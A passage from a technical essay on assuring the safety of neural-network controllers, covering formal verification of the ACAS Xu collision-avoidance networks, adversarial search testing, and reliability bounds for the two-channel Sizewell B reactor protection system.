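But a search can be limited to conditions that occur in normal operation. Uesato and colleagues tested only starting conditions from the distribution on which the agents had trained, and importance sampling gives each failure its proper weight. If the failures found are negligible, the calculation will show it. The result depends on Pr(x), the probability of condition x, which is hard to estimate for rare conditions. Lee and colleagues note, for instance, that their simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful,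 so the sudden manoeuvres it produced are even rarer than the model predicted. A model could just as easily underestimate how often a dangerous condition occurs, which would be a more serious error.

The rarity of an input in past operation does not protect a controller from an attacker. Ring positions of that kind were presumably very rare in Go until someone had a reason to create them. Anyone who objects that a failing input is rare would therefore have to argue that nobody who wants to cause the failure can deliver that input.

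### Limiting what an attacker can reach

Security engineers make that claim when they isolate a control system from outside networks. They cannot list all the failing inputs, but they can reduce the set R, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies this approach to learned components. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with eight other bodies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes.

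In voluntary guidance, the agencies advise operators to send data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access to the network. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of the plant without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They recommend that threat models include adversarial inputs and tampering with training data. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

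The guidance's advice on data flow suits its example, a program that reads generator data and recommends maintenance. A learned controller has to send commands into the plant, so one-way data export cannot isolate it. A human cannot approve each output of a flight controller that acts ten times a second, and CISA warns that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice. For fast control, most of the protection would have to come from the thresholds and the fallback.

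Securing the computer network also leaves some inputs exposed. Anyone near an airport can change a camera's view without touching a computer, and another aircraft can choose its own path. It is also hard to limit what an attacker knows, because a supplier may sell the same neural network to many plants. An attacker may not even need that network, since the KataGo attack occasionally worked on other Go programs it had not been trained against. Limiting access is therefore a good defence for a sensor inside a locked reactor building but a weak one for a camera on a runway.

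### What an empty search is worth

When a search ends without a failure, either there is none to find or the search missed it. Lee and colleagues say this about the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near-collision. The rule that n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate does not apply, because the runs were not drawn at random from the operational profile.

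The result can still count as evidence if the tester knows how good the search is. Let θ be the prior probability that no reachable input causes failure, and s the chance that the search would find a failure if there were one. The earlier formula for a prior belief in no faults then applies, with 1 − s in place of (1 − p)ⁿ:

confidence that there is no reachable failure = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − s))

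Suppose we are 50% confident before a search that the controller has no failing inputs (θ = 0.5). If the search had a 90% chance of finding a failing input if one existed (s = 0.9), finding none raises our confidence to 91%. If it had only a 20% chance (s = 0.2), finding none raises our confidence to just 56%.

Published results suggest that s can be low for reasons unrelated to the component. When Warner and colleagues raised their search's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 96% to 3%. In the nine rounds of attack on KataGo, three of the repaired versions looked much more robust than the rest. The final attacker beat those versions too, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

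Testers can estimate s by planting known faults, or by running the search on older versions whose failures they already know. These estimates are probably too high, since unknown failures may be of a different kind. One attacker in the KataGo experiments won without any ring, by getting the program to give away two stones for no reason. A search designed around rings would have missed that attack.

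A clean result is more informative about conditions that the testers deliberately sampled. If a component handles 500 randomly chosen leaks with a missing sensor without failing, its failure rate on such leaks is below 0.6% at 95% confidence. Since these leaks make up 1 demand in 1,000, they add at most 6 × 10⁻⁶ to p. Testers would need about 500,000 random demands to support the same limit. The 500 tests provide no evidence about the restart procedure. An assessor should therefore ask which conditions an empty search covered, what access it assumed and how many planted faults it found, and should ask again after every retraining. Only a proof covering all reachable inputs would make s irrelevant.

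## Mathematical proof and the ACAS Xu networks

For a small enough network, a computer can prove that no input in a given region produces a wrong output. Researchers have most often tested this kind of proof on a set of networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### A two-gigabyte table and 45 small networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu uses seven values to look up a score for each of five advisories in a table. The values are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

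The table covers 120 million combinations and holds 600 million scores. It takes up over 2 gigabytes, even after its designers thinned it by a factor of 180. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that this is too large for existing certified flight computers, and that certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A version under 120 megabytes would fit.

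They first trained a single network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which is too slow for a system that may have to assess 30 intruders every second. They then trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five previous advisories. Only one of these runs in a given encounter, and it is slightly faster than the table.

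On average, the networks did well. The single network's advice differed from the table's at 2% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of 45 networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. The networks sometimes do better than the table because they vary smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps. But Julian and colleagues acknowledge that no number of simulations can guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

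### How a verifier covers every input

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is therefore either active or inactive, and in both cases its output is a linear function of its inputs. Once a verifier fixes each unit as active or inactive, the whole network is linear, and standard linear programming can determine whether any input leads to a forbidden output.

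Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.4)

h₂ = max(0, 0.6 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the output y must never exceed 1. The quickest check is to bound each unit separately. Each can reach 0.6, so y is at most 1.2, which is too loose to prove the property because no single input takes both units to 0.6. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases based on h₁. If x is at most 0.4, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 0.6, so y is at most 0.6. If x is at least 0.4, h₁ is at most 0.6 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so y is at most 0.8. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

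To prove a tighter limit, the verifier may have to consider all four combinations.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.6 to 1 | x − 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Inactive | Active | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 − x | 0.6 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | – | – |

The output therefore never exceeds 0.6. If the limit were 0.5999, the verifier would return a counterexample, such as x = 1. Only 2 inputs in 10,000 break that limit, so 1,000 random tests would have an 82% chance of missing them all, but their rarity doesn't make them harder for the linear program to find.

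The number of combinations doubles with each unit, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The paper's verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and then repairs the mismatch. It postpones splitting on a unit until it has made five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

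### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the 45 networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
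| 3. With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. The same with a slower intruder straight ahead and flying away | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. The network gives one particular advisory throughout a region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
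| 8. With large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they can rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away.

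Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. They proved that no change of the sizes they tried could alter it around three of five sample points, but they found changes that altered it around the other two.

The properties cover very different amounts of the input space. Property 3 applies to an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft at high speed. That region is about one part in 40 million, by volume, of the input range each network was built for. Property 7 covers the whole range for one network, and it was the only property tested on a single network that Reluplex could not finish checking.

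### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output, but a collision depends on a sequence of outputs, because each turn changes the geometry that determines the next advisory. A network could therefore satisfy every property in the table and still steer an aircraft into an intruder.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

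Their method works backwards from the collision. They began with every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation, and divided these states into about 1.27 million pieces by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each piece, a program computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those earlier states, and kept only the ones in which the advice would have led to the collision. It repeated this step second by second. If no earlier states remained, that collision could not happen. If the program reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart and the system was not yet active, it had found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

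Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before the networks received them, to keep the number of network runs finite. A collision in this rounded system might not occur in the original, so they replayed each one with exact inputs. If no collision occurred, they repeated the search with finer rounding.

The program usually found a collision in the original system in under a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, which turned as soon as the intruder came into range but too late to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. When the advice switched, the intruder was directly behind the aircraft, where the measured angle jumps from −180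 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause.

The second encounter is the most troubling because the collision would not have happened without the system. Bak and Tran point out that comparing the number of collisions with and without a system can hide such cases. The networks' average in simulation was as good as the table's, but that did not protect an aircraft in this position.

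They also measured how well random simulation finds these encounters. They ran 100 batches, each with 1.5 million simulations, as many as in an earlier safety study of the networks. A batch had 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when the vertical separation was changing, so more than nine batches in ten would have had none. Random simulation also missed collisions at more extreme speeds. When the vertical separation was changing, the fastest aircraft to collide in the simulations was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964.

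Bak and Tran did prove safety for part of the range. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no intruder that obeys their assumptions can cause a collision. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases, and it applies only to the system with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product so that the proof applies to the system that flies, though this usually makes control slightly worse. Bak and Tran suggest that this approach could be attractive for certification because the verifier only has to run the network, whatever its size or type.

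*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) relaxes the assumption of predictable motion. It uses a verifier to find which advisories a collision-avoidance network might give in each part of the state space, then bounds the probability of a collision when the aircraft's motion is partly random. The proof covers the network's behaviour, but the result is again a probability that depends on how well the model describes the randomness.

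### Proofs without a time limit

Following an encounter second by second gives a result only for the period analyzed. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems, many with short time windows. One problem is to determine whether a car with a small neural cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. Another follows a cart on a spring for 20 seconds. Bak and Tran's longest published encounter is several times longer than either.

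An invariant removes the time limit. It is a set of accident-free states that the system can never leave in one step. A system that starts inside the set stays there forever, so the verifier has to check only a single step from every state in the set. Finding a suitable set is difficult. The main competition for network verifiers includes a group of problems that test candidate sets for control tasks with two to six state variables. The group's designers had trained networks to describe these sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tool settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

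*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a rule that states which actions are safe in each state of the physical system, and a logical proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe forever. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses an action the rule allows. For networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, the paper proves safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and lists the regions with counterexamples in others.

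### Larger networks and rounding errors

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex took a total of about four and a half days to prove property 1 for 41 networks. In the VNN-COMP 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with less than two minutes allowed for each. The properties held in 139 queries and failed in 47. One of those tools, α,β-CROWN, won that year and again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first of 13 tools.

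Image networks are harder to verify. On 200 queries about small colour photographs, using networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 100 properties, found 29 counterexamples and left 71 unanswered. The competition also includes two vision transformers, a type of network that failed against new attackers in the Go experiments. Their designers had to make them unusually small so that verification tools could attempt them, and they correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary images.

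Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It regularly checked its accumulated error and restarted from the original equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct proof. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by up to a millionth, the number of wrong answers they attributed to one tool, NNV, rose from 0 to 19.

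The 2026 competition checks each counterexample on a fixed software version. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the limit by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program rounds its results too. Unless engineers account for rounding on a flight computer, they verify a slightly different controller from the one they install. They could prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or analyse that computer's exact arithmetic.

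Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples, where any claimed proof is probably wrong. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a proof depends on

A proof about a network needs a human-written specification, which may be too strict, as property 2 was, or cover very little, as property 3 does. A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the plant. Bak and Tran's limited proof would no longer apply if the intruder turned, or if the aircraft took two seconds to respond. Both kinds of proof start from the numbers that reach the network, so they depend on accurate sensor readings.

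Within these limits, a proof solves two of the three problems with averages. It covers every input in the region, rare or common, so the result does not depend on the operational profile. An attacker who can choose any input in the region also cannot make the network violate the property. But an attacker who falsifies the intruder's position can still cause a collision, because the network then gives the right advice for the false position instead of the real one.

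The third problem, failures that occur together, requires a closed-loop proof. A proof about single outputs rules out a series of forbidden outputs, but not a series of permitted turns that ends in a collision. Every aircraft with the same networks would make those turns in the same encounter. All three problems remain outside the region that the proof covers.

### Why cameras are hard to specify

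An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, each with a physical meaning, so "an intruder straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on distance, angle and speed. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and nobody can write limits on them that include every image of a No Entry sign and exclude all other images.

Researchers usually specify a neighbourhood of a known image instead. The verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by at most some small amount, such as one step of brightness in 255. Such a proof covers faint noise, but not glare or a sign seen from another angle, and it applies to only one image. A developer who reports that 90% of test images have such a proof is reporting an average, with the same weaknesses as any other.

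Specifying the camera's movement is more realistic, but existing proofs cover very small movements. In one competition problem, an indoor camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The taxiing aircraft in the runway-sign example travels about 150,000 times as far between two images.

A third approach puts a second network in front of the controller to generate the camera images. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, this leaves the verifier with only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Six tools in the 2025 competition settled all 60 queries about this combination, and 59 of the properties held. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate. If that network never produces glare on wet tarmac, the proofs do not apply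 to real images with such glare.

### Keeping part of the table

Another advantage of ACAS Xu over a camera system is that its networks copy a table that already gives an answer for every encounter. Engineers at Airbus and ANITI, an AI research institute in Toulouse, propose to check the networks against that table and use the table wherever the two disagree. Pagetti (2023) describes the part of the table they keep as a safety net for inputs on which the networks do not replicate the table well. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents combining the networks with this part as a way to compress the table while keeping the system safe and certifiable. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses ACAS Xu to work out how such a system could meet the planned aviation standard for machine learning.

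A verifier can make this comparison for every input. The original system uses the table entry for the nearest grid point, so each grid point's cell has one advisory. The verifier can check whether the network gives that advisory throughout the cell. A strict check would fail along most boundaries between advisories, because the network's boundaries will not follow the cell edges exactly. The engineers would have to accept either neighbouring advisory there, or keep more of the table.

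This could still save memory. The first single network disagreed with the table at about 2% of grid points, and 2% of 2 gigabytes is 40 megabytes, a third of what older flight computers can hold. The system would also have to store a list of the cells that need the table, and any further cells where the verifier could not finish.

The combination can be no safer than the table. Bak and Tran tested the networks, so their results do not show which of the collisions the table would have avoided. In the encounter where the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range, the table might have done no better. An assessor would still need a closed-loop analysis of the table, and the combination would no longer avoid the few collisions that the networks' smoother advice prevented. Developers trained the runway-sign detector because nobody could write a table for that task, so it has no table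 to fall back on.

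## A complex channel backed by a simple one at Sizewell B

When a component is too complex to verify, engineers can back it up with a second one simple enough to check almost completely. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that has generated electricity since 1995, protects its reactor this way. Its primary protection system runs on computers and has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it constantly tests its own hardware. Its secondary protection system is hard-wired and does not depend on software. Either system can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, used this design to work out what an assessor may claim about the reliability of such a pair.

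### Licensing the software

Nobody thought it plausible to claim that 100,000 lines of code contained no faults, so the primary system was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the "special case procedure" for software-based protection used by the regulator at the time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, a predecessor of today's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). A minister told Parliament that the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype through to production (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). It would not let the software operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

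Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe this as an argument with two legs, one based on how well the developers worked and the other on direct examination of what they built. Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, report that Nuclear Electric reviewed the code its supplier, Westinghouse, had written. Analysts also examined the finished code without running it, using a program-proving tool called MALPAS, according to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, planned to test the running code using a representative set of the equipment and a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

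According to Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016), the primary system also went through 5,000 simulated demands. That many demands without a failure support the claim of 10⁻³ at 99.3% confidence. Bishop and Povyakalo count the testing as part of the programme the regulator required, while Littlewood places the extensive statistical testing after licensing, so they may be describing separate test campaigns.

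Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) explain in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* that the testers used only one of the primary system's four hardware divisions. In operation, the system acts when two of the four agree. If all four run the same software, they have the same defects, so testing one division reveals as much about the code as testing all of them.

### Why nobody could simply multiply

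The requirement for the protection system as a whole was at most one failure in ten million demands (10⁻⁷). Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, reconstructs how the licensing argument seems to have reached that figure. The assessors claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary, which multiply to 10⁻⁷. They knew that the two might not fail independently, but they regarded 10⁻⁴ as very cautious for such a simple system and expected that caution to make up for any dependence.

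Littlewood objects that this trades one quantity against a completely different one. Nobody knew how strong the dependence was or, therefore, how much caution would cover it. Suppose the secondary system really failed on only one demand in a million, a hundred times better than the claim. Those failures might all occur on demands that the primary system also misses, and the pair would then fail with probability 10⁻⁶, ten times the target. To be safe against any dependence, the secondary system would need a true failure probability of 10⁻⁷, and the primary system would then add nothing to the argument.

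### The product bound

Littlewood proposed estimating the chance that the simple channel is not perfect, instead of how often it fails. "Perfect" here means that no design fault will make the channel fail to do its safety job, however long it runs. The assessor calculates the risk of hardware failure separately.

Let A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. If the complex channel succeeds, the system succeeds. If the simple channel is perfect, the system also succeeds. The system can fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does. This gives

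P(system fails on a demand) ≤ A × B

With A = 10⁻³ and B = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁷, the figure Sizewell B needed. The arithmetic is the same as before, but B is the probability that the simple channel has any fault at all, not the fraction of demands on which it fails. A channel that fails on one demand in 10,000 certainly has a fault.

The multiplication is valid because the two events have different sources of chance. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*, picture two urns. One contains every demand the reactor might make, and the other contains every version of the simple channel that its developers might have produced. If A and B are known, the demand drawn from the first urn gives no information about the channel drawn from the second, and vice versa. Failures of the two channels, by contrast, both depend on the same demand, and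 a hard demand makes both more likely. Hard demands don't invalidate the product bound, because it already assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

The bound is still an average, over possible channels as well as over demands. With A = 10⁻³ and B = 10⁻², it is one failure in 100,000 demands, but an actual plant need not have that failure rate. There is a 99% chance that the simple channel is perfect, in which case design faults never defeat the system, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the system might fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. If ten stations install the same simple channel, its design is either perfect at all ten or imperfect at all ten.

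### Doubt about A and B

An assessor does not know A or B, and beliefs about one can depend on beliefs about the other. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor might suspect that the developers misunderstood the reactor, and so consider a fault in the simple channel more likely too.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the job. If they did, A is 10⁻⁴ and B is 10⁻³. If they did not, A is 10⁻² and B is 10⁻¹. A then averages 0.00109 and B averages 0.0109, and the product of these averages is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of A × B is 10⁻⁴, more than eight times as high, because A and B are both high in the same case.

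Few people can put numbers on how their own beliefs depend on each other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask for a third estimate, C, the probability of some fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. If there is such a fault, they assume that both channels fail on every demand. Provided that C covers all the dependence, the bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × A × B

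where A and B now assume that there is no common fault. For small C, this is close to C + A × B.

Littlewood and Rushby's example uses C = 10⁻⁵, A = 10⁻³ and B = 10⁻², which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. Reducing B to 10⁻³, as *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* does, improves the result only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. They think 10⁻⁷ might be a plausible probability for common faults alone. They chose 10⁻⁵ because C also has to absorb the dependence between beliefs, and because British nuclear assessors already accepted no figure below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. With C at 10⁻⁵, nobody could support the original target of 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B, however good the two channels were.

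A different method avoids C by multiplying the assessor's claims about A and B and adding the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B is below 10⁻⁴, the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸ with at least 85% confidence. But the method doesn't bound the failure probability in the other 15% of cases, which can dominate the average. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 95% sure that A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that B is below 10⁻². The highest average failure probability consistent with those beliefs is about 0.05, because A and B could both be close to 1 in the same 5% of cases. If the assessor can also rule out very bad values, by being certain that A is at most 10⁻³ and B at most 10⁻¹, the bound falls to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶.

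### Channels that are almost perfect

Perfection is hard to support by testing. A long run without failures is what one would expect from a perfect channel, but also from one that fails once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues had found earlier that, under the least favourable assumptions, even an endless run of successes does not raise confidence in perfection at all. They therefore defined a "quasi-perfect" channel as one whose failure probability is below some very small number ε. If B is now the probability that the simple channel is not even quasi-perfect, the bound is

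P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − B) + A × B

Setting ε to zero gives the original result. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the choice of ε with a reactor that has two demands a year for 50 years. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect channel would have a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without failure. That may be enough for a single channel, but it would limit the claim for the pair to about 10⁻⁴. A target of 10⁻⁷ requires an ε below 10⁻⁷.

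Successful tests support quasi-perfection, but slowly. In one example, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor starts with a probability of at least 0.9 that the channel is perfect. The upper limit on B is 10% after one successful test, still 2.5% after 100,000, and about one in a million only after 10 million. Progress is slow because the channel's failure probability might be just above ε, and such a channel would pass nearly any shorter test.

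### Unwanted shutdowns and aircraft monitors

The simple channel can also shut down the reactor when nothing is wrong, and the complex channel cannot prevent this. Such a shutdown can happen at any moment, whereas a missed shutdown matters only when there is a demand, perhaps twice a year. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of unwanted shutdowns from the simple channel by the probability that it is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by how often it would cause them if it were. For a reactor, an unwanted shutdown may mostly mean lost revenue.

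Aircraft need a different arrangement because they cannot simply stop. A complex channel does the work, and a simple monitor raises an alarm if that channel breaks a safety rule, so that another system can take over. If the complex channel fails F times per hour and the monitor has a probability B of missing some kind of failure, then

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × B

where M is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. A channel that fails once in a million hours, with B = 10⁻³, would contribute 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Rushby note that aircraft guidelines already accept a monitor of development assurance level A over a working channel of level C as a way to build a level A system.

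False alarms can cancel this benefit. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' displays. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. The fault was in the specified rule, so a monitor that implemented it perfectly would have done the same.

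An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had the opposite problem. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft had selected the one that appeared healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would probably have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

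### A neural network as the complex channel

The product bound depends on the complex channel only through A, so that channel could also be a neural network. Suppose a network recognises dangerous reactor conditions and passes 4,603 representative demands without a failure, which supports A = 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. Using 10⁻³ for A, 10⁻² for B and 10⁻⁵ for C again gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The assessor need not locate the network's failure region or measure its correlation with the simple channel. The bound holds even though the network's errors come in runs, as long as each test is a complete demand, from the first abnormal reading to the shutdown. If the developers retrain the network, they must measure A again, but the evidence for B remains valid.

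A still depends on the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which 3,000 failure-free tests cover five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to 0.04. An attacker who could trigger such a demand every time, without controlling its details, would raise the limit to 0.39. An attacker who can choose the exact input can make A equal to 1 if the network fails on any input the attacker can produce.

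| Who or what determines the demands | A | B | Bound with C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, as in the tests | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Chance, but the rare class has become common | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| An attacker who always causes the rare class | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| An attacker who chooses the exact input | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same attacker against a better simple channel | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |

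Making the network a thousand times more reliable would improve the first row but leave the last two unchanged. Leaving C aside, the bound is B. It no longer depends on an assumption of independence, because a perfect channel works on every demand, regardless of who chooses the demands.

A bound of 0.01 means that there is a 99% chance that no attack on the network can defeat the system and a 1% chance that some attack can, not that one attack in a hundred succeeds. So an attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts if the simple channel is perfect. If it is imperfect, an attacker can search for inputs that defeat both channels, so the assumption that the simple channel fails whenever the network does is less pessimistic than it was for random demands.

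Quasi-perfection does not give the same protection, because ε, like A, is an average over the operational profile. A channel that fails once in ten million demands still has inputs that make it fail, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Against an attacker, the term ε × (1 − B) can therefore grow to 1 − B, and the whole bound to 1. The extension makes testing more useful for ordinary demands, but a bound that holds under deliberate attack still requires a claim of real perfection.

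If either channel can shut down the plant, an attacker can cause an unwanted shutdown by making the network report a danger that isn't there, even if the simple channel works perfectly.

### Shared sensors, missing demands and wrong specifications

The calculation for an attacker assumes that C stays at 10⁻⁵, but it will not if both channels use the same sensor and the attacker can falsify its reading. Even a perfect simple channel would then find nothing wrong, because it would be working correctly from false data. The same can happen without an attacker, as in the accident near Learmonth in 2008, where a flawed program for filtering sensor data had no diverse backup. Nuclear engineers commonly reduce this risk by having the channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Similarly, a camera-based system could have a simple channel that doesn't use the camera,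 such as one that compares an aircraft's position with a stored map of the restricted area. An attacker would then have to fool two sensors, though errors in the map or the position would count as errors of the simple channel.

The bound also applies only to demands that both channels can handle. According to Hansard (1989), the primary system at Sizewell B was meant to protect against all faults, and the secondary only against "the less unlikely" ones. On the rarest faults, the primary system has no backup, so there is no second probability to multiply by. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves such a fault, and the primary system fails on one in 1,000 of these demands. That adds 10⁻⁶ to the system's failure probability, ten times the overall target. A neural network could do much worse, because its training data would contain few examples of such faults. If it failed on a tenth of them, they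 would add 10⁻⁴.

A wrong specification can undermine both the proof and the tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood show that, assuming the worst about a wrong specification, an assessor who is 99% sure that the specification is right can be at most 99% sure of a conclusion proved from it. For statistical evidence, 4,603 failure-free demands leave a 1% doubt about the claim of 10⁻³. If the assessor also has a 1% doubt about the assumptions behind the test, the total is about 2%. More testing can remove the first 1% but not the second. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, a misunderstanding that affects both channels belongs in C, while a mistake in only the simple channel's specification belongs in B.

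### Putting a value on B

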